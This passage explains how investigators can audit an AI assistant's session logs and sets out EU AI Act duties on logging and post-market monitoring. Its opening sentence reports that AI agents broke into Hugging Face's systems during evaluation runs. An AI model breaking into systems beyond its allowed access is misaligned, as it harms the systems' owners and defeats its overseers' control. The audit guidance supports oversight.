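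Investigators with access to the logs can do more. For example, METR, an outside investigator, published a report in August 2026 on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although the report concerned evaluation runs rather than users' conversations.

What an investigator can verify depends on who chooses the sessions. If the housing office hands over 200 sessions that it chose, the investigator can check the labels but not the failure rate. To check the rate, the investigator has to draw sessions from the complete list, including those the office excluded. The investigator also has to compare the length of the list with a separate count, such as the web server's, to see whether the office lost or deleted sessions before the audit began. The investigator could read the sample on the office's own computers rather than copy every session, which would expose fewer users.

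### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some logging and review compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. The housing office would need legal advice on whether an assistant that tells people they "probably qualify" counts as high-risk. Many general chatbots will not.

Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered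 by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator might also meet Article 12 with a record of events that omits the retrieved pages, and an auditor could not use that record to check whether a claim had support.

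Article 72 is closer to a log audit. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, it requires providers to have a written plan and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data under it on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

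The starting date for Article 72 is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since the act's general date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for part of Annex I. But the postponed sections include both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, so it is hard to see what a provider could breach before the later dates.

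The 2026 amendment also strengthens outside verification. The EU's AI Office generally supervises an assistant that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It may order access to the system, require the company to retain the data needed to assess compliance, and appoint independent auditors. National authorities would normally supervise an assistant that the housing office built on another company's model. Article 72 itself does not require a provider to publish what its monitoring finds, so a public report like the housing office's would still be voluntary.
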